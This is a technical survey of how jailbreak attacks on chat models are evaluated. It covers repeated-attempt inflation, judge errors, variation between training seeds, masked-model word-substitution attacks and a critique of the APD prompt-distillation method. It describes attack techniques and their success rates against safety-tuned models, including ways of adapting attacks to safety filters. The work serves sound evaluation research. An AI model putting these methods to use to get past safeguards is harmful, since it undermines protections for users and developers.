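If each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of N = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 86.7%. An attack that fails on 98% of attempts can therefore have a high success rate if the tester allows enough attempts and counts a single success as enough.

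Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks. One took 392 responses per request and scored 89%, while the other took one response and scored 31%. The original researchers concluded that the first attack was more effective, but even an attack with a 1% chance of success per response would score 98% over 392 independent responses. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with output randomness set high, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

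A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, it will report a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt failed. They also sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 100 times each. With one response per request, none passed any of their scoring rules. With 100, the success rate was 100% when scored by refusal phrases and 50% by the graded score, and an informal reading of the responses put it at about 42%. Repeated sampling did expose real failures, but scoring by refusal phrases overstated their number by about a factor of two.

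A judge's false positives distort results most on the hardest requests, because these produce few real successes. On the 20 hardest prompts in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all the successes the judge reported were false, and these false successes made up about 1.4% of responses. If those errors were independent, 100 attempts per prompt would produce at least one false success on about 76% of such prompts.

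The formula is correct if all requests are equally hard, but otherwise putting the average p into it overstates the success rate over repeated attempts. Suppose p averages 2%, but half the requests have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half can't succeed at all. After 100 attempts per request, the success rate is 49.2%, not 86.7%, because extra attempts don't help with the impossible half. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2% however many attempts the tester makes.

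Chouldechova and colleagues found a case where the spread of success rates across requests mattered more than the average. Over most of the range they tested, making a model's output more random left the success rate for single responses at about 20%. But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Attempts on the same request can also be correlated. The chance that they all fail is

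P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × …

If one failure makes the next more likely, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is smaller than 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the extreme case, all the attempts succeed or fail together, and 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Prompts from a masked language model that changes one word at a time are probably correlated in this way, since each version shares most of its wording with the last. A search that learns from the target's replies may do better than the formula, because p rises during the search. Since nobody can know the correlation in advance, Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

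### Variation between training runs

Nearly all these tests use a single checkpoint (one saved version of a trained model). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same prompts would work if the developer trained the model again. They used three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. The runs for each recipe differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each pretrained model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

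Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. The random seed explains little of the drop between runs. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, tiny differences in how the processors carried out the calculations produced a model that matched the original only slightly better than a run with another seed would.

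Some of the prompts came from 91 templates, which the researchers ranked by success rate on each model. The same template ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

| Lead of one template over another on the first model | Reversed after a new post-training seed | Reversed after a new pretraining seed |
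|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percentage points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 percentage points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

If one generator's template beats another's by 15 points on a single checkpoint, the difference may reflect that checkpoint more than the generators. The result is still useful to a developer about to release that checkpoint. Showing that one method is better in general requires tests on models from several pretraining runs, and a developer who retrains a model should repeat the test.

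The templates still worked on other models. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and found that they worked 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data. Part of the change in which templates ranked highest comes from noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts and the best template differed in a third of pairs of models even within the same pretraining run.

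The judge in this study put the average rate of non-refusal at 52.8%, which the researchers corrected to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. Their own labels for 1,200 responses still showed a clear difference between models from the same run and models from different runs. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in the much bigger models that companies deploy.

### A fair comparison of two generators

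To test whether a masked language model writes better adversarial prompts than an autoregressive one, a tester should give both models the same requests, and complying with those requests should actually be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political category, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Duplicates also give one kind of request extra weight. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set, asked for instructions for making the same kind of weapon.

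Which attack has the higher success rate can depend on how many attempts each one gets. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches of up to five rounds and the story had one attempt. When rewriting had one search and the story had five attempts, the story led by 66% to 16%. A fair test would give both generators the same number of responses from the target. It would also include a baseline that sends the unmodified request that many times, to show how much the new wording adds.

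Two generators given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation, because a masked language model needs many more runs than an autoregressive one to score a prompt. The tester should count the runs of the generator, the target and the judge, along with any training. Both generators must also have the same access to the target. If only one sees the target's replies during its search, the tester can't separate the quality of the writing from the value of the feedback.

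The same final judge should evaluate both generators, and it should differ from the scorer that guides the search, because a search can exploit its scorer without getting useful answers. For this reason, *JailbreakBench* doesn't allow submissions to use the benchmark's judge. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast scorer steered the attack, and a success counted only if at least four of five other judge models confirmed it. People should still label a sample of responses to each generator's prompts, including some that the judge rejected, to estimate the judge's false positive and false negative rates.

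The results then need confidence intervals. A success rate of 64% on 50 requests has a 95% interval of about 50% to 76%, so many published differences could be due to chance. Comparing the generators request by request gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose generator A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and generator B on 50. If A alone succeeds on 15 requests and B alone on 5, the 95% interval for A's lead is about 1 to 19 percentage points. If A alone succeeds on 35 and B alone on 25, the lead is still 10 points, but the interval is about −5 to 25, which includes zero.

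These intervals account only for variation in the choice of requests. To include the randomness of the search, the tester has to repeat the whole procedure from the start, because 100 responses within one run are not 100 repetitions of the experiment. To support a claim about more than one checkpoint, the tester also has to repeat the procedure on models from several pretraining runs and report how much A's lead varies between them.

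## Replacing words with a masked model

Researchers used masked language models against text classifiers before anyone used them against chatbots. A text classifier gives a text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The attacker changes a few words so that the classifier gives the wrong label, although a person would still give the right one. Two attacks from 2020, BAE and BERT-Attack, took their replacement words from BERT. Their success rates are now only of historical interest because they describe classifiers from 2019 and 2020. Later checks on how often the edits changed the meaning matter more for prompts, since a reworded request is useless to a tester if its meaning has changed.

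### TextFooler, the earlier baseline

Both attacks built on TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler deletes each word of a text in turn to find which ones the classifier relies on most. It then replaces those words with synonyms, which it finds by comparing word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. On MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the researchers changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

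TextFooler's weakness is that it uses the same vector for a word in every sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list of synonyms for "poor" might include "broke". A masked language model uses the rest of the sentence, so it is more likely to suggest a word like "terrible".

### A worked example

BAE needs only the probabilities that the classifier gives to each label. Suppose the classifier reads "The film was so dull that I fell asleep" and gives "negative" a probability of 0.92. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

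BAE first ranks the words by influence:

influence of a word = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | text without the word)

Deleting "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.55, so the influence of "dull" is 0.37. Deleting "asleep" lowers it to 0.77 and deleting "film" to 0.87, so their influences are 0.15 and 0.05. BAE therefore starts by masking "dull" and takes BERT's 50 most probable candidates for the blank in "The film was so ___ that I fell asleep".

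Next, BAE filters the candidates. It removes very common words such as "the", words of a different part of speech and, in sentiment tasks, known antonyms. It then uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the original and edited sentences into vectors u and v, and calculates

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BAE rejects candidates that score below 0.8 and tries the rest on the classifier.

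| Candidate for "dull" | BERT's probability | Sentence similarity | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| long | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| slow | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| relaxing | 0.01 | 0.74 | Not tested |

None of the candidates changes the label, so BAE keeps "slow", which lowers the probability of "negative" the most, and moves on to "asleep". If any had changed the label, BAE would have used the one with the highest similarity and stopped. BERT's suggestions for "asleep", such as "ill" and "silent", all fail the similarity test, so BAE leaves the word unchanged. For "film", BERT suggests "movie" and "picture". "Movie" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.57, and "picture" lowers it to 0.46, which changes the label to "positive".

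The result is "The picture was so slow that I fell asleep", with two of nine words changed (22%). A person would still call this review negative, so the attack has found a real mistake. If the filter had let "relaxing" through, the classifier might also have switched to "positive", but that label would have been reasonable.

BAE can also insert words. It puts a mask next to an existing word, as in "The ___ film was so dull", and lets BERT fill it, so all the original words stay in place.

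*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) changed two of these steps. It measures a word's influence by replacing the word with a mask token instead of deleting it, but leaves the word visible when using BERT to generate candidates. BERT can still make a prediction there because its training left some of the words selected for prediction unchanged. The visible word steers BERT towards similar words. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit the remaining context just as well.

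Because BERT-Attack leaves the words visible, it also needs only one run of BERT to get candidates for every position, while BAE needs a new run for each word it masks. But BERT-Attack's later candidates don't take earlier changes into account. In the example, it would choose a replacement for "film" from predictions made before "dull" was replaced.

### Accuracy before and after

Li and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers trained for each task, using 1,000 test texts per dataset. Yelp contains business reviews, IMDB full-length film reviews, and AG News news items labeled by topic. The last dataset contains articles labeled as real or fake.

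| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% |

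BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler did, but it changed fewer words. On IMDB it changed about nine words per review and queried the classifier 454 times, compared with 1,134 times for TextFooler. TextFooler did better on the very short texts in SNLI, where the attacked sentences averaged eight words. It cut accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues suspect that replacing words by context works less well when there is so little context.

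The edits also transferred poorly between film review classifiers. When reviews were altered to fool one model, the other models' accuracy on them was still 71% to 87%. The edits transferred better on MNLI, where the other models' accuracy was 43% to 60%.

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested BAE on seven datasets of short texts. Besides reviews, these included sets for detecting opinions (MPQA), separating subjective from objective sentences (Subj) and sorting questions by type (TREC). The results for a BERT classifier were:

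| Dataset | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BAE, replacing words | After BAE, replacing and inserting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 19.2% |
| MPQA | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 24.3% |
| Subj | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 58.5% |
| TREC | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 20.2% |

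BAE's replacements alone were weaker than TextFooler on every dataset except TREC, and BAE was clearly stronger only when it used insertions. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB tests used only 100 sentences each, so a four-point gap there is four sentences. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's replacements may have little effect on a classifier also built from BERT. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack used BERT against the same kind of classifier and did better than TextFooler.

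"BAE: BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification" doesn't give the average share of words that its attack changed. On TREC, whose questions average fewer than eight words, the attack stopped improving once it could change 40% to 50% of the words, or three or four per question.

TextFooler's results also differ widely between papers. On MR, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' test, but only to 30.7% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. Comparing figures from different papers is therefore unreliable, even when the attack and dataset have the same names.

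### What human raters said

All three teams asked people to label some of the edited texts. Garg and Ramakrishnan had three annotators judge the sentiment of sentences from three datasets. The annotators correctly labelled 90% to 96% of the originals, 84% to 85% of the sentences with BAE's replacements and 79% to 83% of those with TextFooler's. On the two datasets with the clearest figures, they rated the naturalness of BAE's replacements 3.9 out of 5, TextFooler's 3.2 and 3.4, and the originals about 4.3. Inserting words as well lowered the ratings, although those sentences were closer to the originals by Universal Sentence Encoder similarity.

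Li and colleagues found that people labelled 91% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of the edited ones. On MNLI, human accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, so some of the classifier's supposed errors were probably correct labels for text whose meaning had changed. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues found that people's labels for original and edited MR sentences agreed 92% of the time. They also asked people whether each edited sentence was similar to the original. The answers averaged 0.91, with "similar" counted as 1 and "ambiguous" as 0.5.

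### How often the edits change the meaning

These ratings depend on what the researchers asked. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that people may call two passages similar because only a few words differ. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and a person might well have judged the edited text negative too.

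Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker, and TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They recommend treating an attack's goal, such as a changed label, separately from its constraints, such as preserving the meaning. Otherwise, one attack can look better than another just because its constraints are looser.

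In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) applied a similar test to BAE, BERT-Attack and TextFooler. They showed raters 100 individual changes from each attack, with the surrounding words, and asked whether each change preserved the meaning of the fragment. Raters at least somewhat agreed for 24% of TextFooler's changes, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

Since most attacks change several words, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many attacks contained only acceptable changes:

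share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single changes that preserve the meaning. With q = 0.07, an attack that changes one word has a 7% chance of being valid, and one that changes two has a 0.5% chance. They estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

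The percentages are uncertain because they come from 100 changes per attack and treat the changes as independent. Hauser and colleagues think the estimates are, if anything, too high, since people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But the standard is also stricter than a sentiment test needs, because a review can lose some of its exact meaning and remain clearly negative. This is how people could still label 85% of BERT-Attack's film reviews correctly. The edits often exposed real mistakes by the classifier, but they rarely kept the full meaning of the original text.

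In the versions that Hauser and colleagues tested, BAE required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack required only 0.2. BAE succeeded on 14% of AG News texts and BERT-Attack on 79%, so a strict filter removed most of the successes. Yet raters liked the changes that passed BAE's filter least of all. A high sentence similarity score evidently doesn't guarantee that the new word means the same as the one it replaced.

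In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had changed in AG News and compared BERT's top 30 candidates for each with WordNet, a database of English synonyms. With the original word masked, an average of 0.08 of the 30 candidates were synonyms in the right sense, or about one for every 12 words replaced. With the word left unmasked, the average was 0.14. Antonyms averaged 0.06 and 0.09. WordNet's lists are narrow, so some of the other candidates may have been acceptable, and the attacks would have filtered out many bad ones, but the candidates still include very few synonyms for a filter to keep.

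This follows from BERT's training, which rewards words that fit the context whether or not they mean the same as the original. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and give the example "the food was good", where "bad" fits just as well as "good".

### From labels to open text

A classifier returns a probability for each label, so an attacker can see whether an edit helped even when the label stays the same. Attacks on a chatbot are harder to guide because a judge has to score its text output, and a plain refusal gives little evidence of whether the last edit brought the model closer to complying.

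The bigger problem is that an edit can remove the request. Suppose developers train a film site's chatbot not to give away endings, and it refuses to answer "How does the film end?" If a masked model replaces "end" with "begin", the chatbot answers, and a rule that checks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack. But the chatbot has done nothing wrong, because the new question isn't about the ending.

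Ranking words by influence makes it more likely that a replacement will change what the request asks for. The word with the most influence on a refusal is often the one that makes the request forbidden, so the attack tries to replace it first. The same can happen with sentiment words in a review, but a review only has to stay positive or negative, while a request has to keep asking for the same thing.

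Jin and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. Given the premise "a kid with red hat is running", the statement "a kid is running" must be true, but "a girl is running" may not be. Changing "kid" to "girl" would not change the sentiment of a film review, but here it changes the correct answer. A test of a safety-tuned model therefore has to compare each response with the original request, not the edited one.

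### Two tests on safety-tuned models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, tested edits proposed by BERT on six very different chat models, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, between 93.1% and 100% of the attacks succeeded on each model, under a generous rule that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. In the same test, GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to choose tokens, succeeded on only 1.4% of requests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 after developing its prompts on the 7-billion-parameter version. BERT also wrote its edits much faster than a Llama 2 model used for the same job.

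The attack's success rate on GPT-4 was 97.7% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 63.6% when a GPT-4 judge also had to confirm that the response was harmful. Some of the difference may come from edits that removed the harmful request, though vague or evasive answers would also widen the gap. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the judge's verdicts also guided the search. A second judge rated the average harmfulness of GPT-4's responses at 2.53 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Llama 2's. When Lin and colleagues filtered Llama 2's prompts with a safety classifier, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 11.2%. It rose to 60.7% after they adapted the attack to the filter.

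The comparison with GCG needs some caution too. Lin and colleagues separately tested a version of GCG that develops its prompts on several models at once, but left it out of this comparison. Their main test allowed repeated attempts, so it measured more than whether a single finished prompt would transfer.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *CCJA*, instead used a masked language model to keep adversarial prompts fluent. Their attack changes only the text that accompanies the request, so the request is not lost. It requires white-box access. They compared it with GCG and three other attacks on seven open models, four of which are shown in the table. They judged success by checking for refusal phrases and measured perplexity with GPT-2. The starting text is the wording before the attack revised it.

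| Target model | Success, GCG | Success, CCJA | Success, starting text | Perplexity, GCG | Perplexity, CCJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.61% | 67.17% | 15.60% | 422.96 | 86.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.12% | 80.68% | 36.40% | 124.55 | 27.43 |
| Vicuna 13B | 96.92% | 97.67% | 69.69% | 213.98 | 45.13 |
| Guanaco 13B | 97.69% | 98.63% | 86.69% | 239.74 | 45.13 |

On Llama 2, CCJA succeeded less often than GCG but produced much more predictable text. When a safety classifier judged the responses, the gap in success rate narrowed from 8.4 percentage points to 3.5 (61.72% for CCJA and 65.23% for GCG). On Llama 3, CCJA did better than GCG on both measures, though AutoDAN, which starts from human-written prompts, nearly matched it at 80.23%. The revisions mattered most on the two Llama models. On Guanaco, the starting text alone got past the model's refusals for most requests.

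The paper reports identical perplexities, to two decimal places, on Vicuna 13B and Guanaco 13B for CCJA and three of the other four attacks. The perplexities for one attack, BEAST, are also identical on two versions of Mistral. Prompts developed separately for each model would be very unlikely to have perplexities that match so exactly. The researchers may have reused prompts or copied figures into the wrong row, but the paper doesn't explain the repetition. The Llama 2 values aren't among the repeated ones, but the repetition makes the whole set of perplexities less trustworthy.

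A perplexity of 86 also doesn't guarantee good English. Some of the paper's sample prompts contain doubled words and broken sentences, so a person might notice something wrong even in prompts that pass a perplexity filter.

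## Distilling a larger model's prompts into BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

BAE and BERT-Attack took their replacement words from the released version of BERT, which had not been trained to write prompts. Distillation is one way to add that training. A small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher's outputs and can then work without the teacher. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (APD), trained small encoders this way to rewrite jailbreak prompts. They report very high success rates, but APD also relies on existing templates and up to 100 attempts per request, so it's hard to tell how much the distillation adds.

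### How distillation works

Standard training adjusts a model towards the one token that came next in a text. A teacher model gives every token a probability, so the student model also learns which other tokens would have been reasonable. Suppose the teacher and student both continue "The film was so", and only three words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
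|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| boring | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| long | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Before training, the KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226. After training it is about 0.040, and it would reach zero only if the two distributions were identical. Swapping teacher and student in the first calculation gives 0.311, so the order matters. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) explains that developers usually add the KL divergence to the ordinary next-token loss.

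They can also first soften the distributions by dividing the models' raw scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the less likely words have more influence on the student.

### Different vocabularies and positions

According to *CSD* (2026), standard distillation assumes the two models share a vocabulary and make their predictions at the same points in the text. Suppose the teacher has a single token for "unwatchable", while the student builds the word from "un", "watch" and "able". If the teacher gives "unwatchable" a probability of 0.3, the student has no single token probability to compare with it, because its probability for "un" also covers "unfunny" and "uneven". The comparable number is the product of the student's probabilities for all three pieces, such as 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

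*Knowledge Distillation of Russian Language Models with Reduction of Vocabulary* (2022) tests one remedy, which is to match the models only on tokens that both vocabularies contain. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) warn that methods built around shared tokens can suppress other tokens that a task depends on. They use a projection, a table of weights that converts one model's probabilities into the other's vocabulary, with starting values based on how the tokens are spelled. *CSD* instead compares sequences of tokens that spell the same text. With a Llama 3.1 student, its method beat continued ordinary training by 2.17 to 4.43 points. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) presents its method as the first to work between very different vocabularies, so distilling between them was still a research problem in the year APD appeared.

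An autoregressive teacher's predictions are also offset by one position from a masked student's. When Llama reads "The film was so dull", its output at "so" predicts the next word, such as "dull" or "long", while BERT's output at "so" predicts the word at that position, such as "so" or "very". Comparing the two outputs position by position would therefore train BERT to write each word one place too early. To avoid this, a developer has to compare BERT's output at each position with the teacher's output at the previous position.

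Even with that shift, the teacher predicts each word only from the words to its left, so it may give "funny" a high probability where the words to its right rule it out. A student that imitated this prediction closely would learn to ignore the words on the right, even though the reason for using a masked model is that it can use them.

### Teacher, students and templates

APD starts with ten jailbreak templates from existing collections, selected to be short, varied, hard to detect and likely to draw harmful responses. The researchers combine these with harmful requests and train the teacher further on the resulting prompts. They then train the student to match the teacher's outputs while some of the words are masked. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the student rewrites prompts and sends them to the target. It receives rewards for avoiding a refusal, getting a harmful response and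 producing a new prompt. APD needs only the target's replies, so it works with black-box access.

The main efficiency figures use the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the teacher and the smaller BERT as the student. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe APD as the first method to distil jailbreaking ability from large language models into small ones. *KDA* (2025) had distilled several attack methods into one model earlier that year, so the newer part of APD is its use of small encoders.

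The researchers also used RoBERTa and ALBERT as students. Comparing the three models tests more than their ability to learn from a teacher. Their vocabularies differ, so each student's outputs have to be matched to Llama's in a different way, and one student could do better only because its tokens correspond more closely to Llama's. The version of BERT they used also lowercases its input. ALBERT was trained to restore short phrases, which might help it fill neighbouring blanks.

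Even before distillation, RoBERTa predicts masked words better than BERT, and it might generate better prompts for that reason alone. A fair comparison would therefore test each encoder with and without distillation.

### Reported success rates

The main test used the 520 requests in AdvBench and four target models, all now long out of date. The researchers counted successes in two ways, by checking for the absence of refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether the response was harmful. They also tested APD on HarmBench, which has more than 400 requests and comes from the same project as the HarmBench judge.

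| Target | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, judged harmful | HarmBench, student | HarmBench, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 69.2% | 63.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7% | 99.6% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.1% | 96.6% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The last two columns come from a table whose caption doesn't name the test, but the table's figures for GPT-4 and Vicuna match the judged HarmBench results elsewhere in the paper.

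On GPT-4, the success rate on AdvBench drops by 27 points when the judge must also rate the response harmful. The judged rate differs even more between AdvBench and HarmBench, falling from 96.6% to 50.0% on Llama 2 and from 99.6% to 56.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. HarmBench may be harder because it includes other kinds of request, such as copyright violations. The templates may also favor AdvBench. They come from UltraSafety, a collection of harmful requests paired with effective jailbreak prompts, and its creators used AdvBench as one of their starting points. Some templates may have entered the collection because they worked on AdvBench requests.

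Some of the AdvBench percentages are also impossible for a single test of 520 requests. For example, the reported rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 99.7%, but 518 successes would give 99.6% and 519 would give 99.8%. The researchers may have averaged several runs or used a different number of requests.

They compared APD with seven earlier attacks. These are the judged success rates on AdvBench:

| Attack | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
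|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Not reported | 15.2% | 43.1% | 87.5% |
| AutoDAN | Not reported | 72.9% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| PAIR | 30.0% | 34.0% | 4.0% | 41.9% |
| TAP | 11.9% | 15.4% | 23.5% | 25.6% |
| DeepInception | 22.7% | 40.0% | 31.2% | 41.5% |
| BlackDAN | 28.0% | 44.8% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| LLM-Virus | 36.5% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| APD | 69.2% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 99.6% |

APD's lead over LLM-Virus is large only on GPT-4. LLM-Virus, which uses an evolutionary search to alter known jailbreak templates, equals APD on Llama 2 and comes within about three points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna. On those three targets, good templates and a search achieved most of APD's success without a distilled encoder. The lead on GPT-4 is more interesting, but it would be much stronger evidence if both attacks had received the same number of responses from the target.

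### Time and memory

BERT has 11.3 times fewer parameters than the Llama teacher and writes a prompt 3.7 times as fast, in 0.23 seconds instead of 0.86. However, writing the prompt is a small part of the work. A complete attack takes 1.9 minutes with APD, compared with 2.0 for BlackDAN, 12 for AutoDAN and 15 for GCG. Replacing the teacher with BERT saves 0.63 seconds per attempt, or about a minute if an attack uses all 100 attempts.

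Training APD takes another 76.4 minutes. Spread over 520 requests, that adds about 9 seconds to each, which brings APD's total to roughly 2.05 minutes per request and cancels its small advantage over BlackDAN. The training time would matter less to someone who used the same student for thousands of requests.

The paper's memory figure of 11.68 MB is too small to cover the whole attack. BERT's 109 million parameters would take about 14 MB even at one bit each, and they take 438 MB at the common 32 bits. The figure may cover only the extra memory used for one prompt. An early version of the paper lists two consumer graphics cards as the hardware and the latest lists four much more powerful processors, but the main timings are the same in both. The latest version probably reuses the old measurements.

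### Gaps in the training method

The stated loss for the teacher is the squared difference between a prompt's harmfulness score and the teacher's prediction of that score. If the judge scores a prompt at 0.8 and the teacher predicts 0.6, the loss is 0.04. This would train Llama to recognise harmful prompts, but the loss has no term for the words of a prompt, so it is unclear how Llama would get better at writing them. The algorithm for this stage also lists the teacher as frozen but then updates it.

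The paper includes masked training in its name for the first stage, but the method section gives no formula for the masked-token loss. It is therefore unclear which words the encoder had to restore and whether it learned from the original words, the teacher's predictions or both.

Because the models have different vocabularies, the researchers pass each model's scores through a projection layer that gives both the same number of outputs, and then calculate the KL divergence. They don't say that the layers take the tokens' spelling into account, as the projection built by Sreenivas and colleagues does. If both layers are trained, they could learn to give the same constant output for every text, which would reduce the divergence to zero without teaching BERT anything. If the layers keep their random starting values, each output mixes the scores of many tokens, and nothing links "terrible" in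 one vocabulary to "terrible" in the other.

The published algorithm also doesn't shift the teacher's predictions by one position. It gives both models the same masked text, although Llama wasn't originally trained on masked text. The researchers' code may handle these steps properly, but their description doesn't establish that BERT learned Llama's choice of words.

The reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In the latest version of the algorithm, each of the three rewards is zero or positive, and the program counts a prompt as successful when their total is above zero. A refused prompt would therefore count as a success just for being new. This could be a mistake in the notation, and the main tables use separate success measures. But if the code worked this way, the student would often have stopped searching before it found a prompt that worked.

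### What the ablations measure

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and test what remains. The paper gives judged success rates on HarmBench for six versions of APD:

| Version | GPT-4 | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.0% | 86.2% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 57.1% | 83.3% |
| Without distillation | 54.5% | 85.7% |
| With a fixed temperature | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| Without random choice of template | 23.7% | 36.4% |
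| Without "adversarial knowledge transfer" | 2.1% | 78.5% |

The figures without distillation are identical to the teacher's in the comparison of teacher and student, so removing distillation seems to mean that Llama wrote the prompts itself. This comparison tests whether BERT can replace Llama, but not whether distillation improved BERT.

The student also beats the model it imitates, which is surprising. Reinforcement learning may explain most of the difference. Without reinforcement learning, BERT scores 57.1% on GPT-4 against the teacher's 54.5%, and 83.3% on Vicuna against 85.7%. If each test used about 400 requests, these differences could easily be due to chance.

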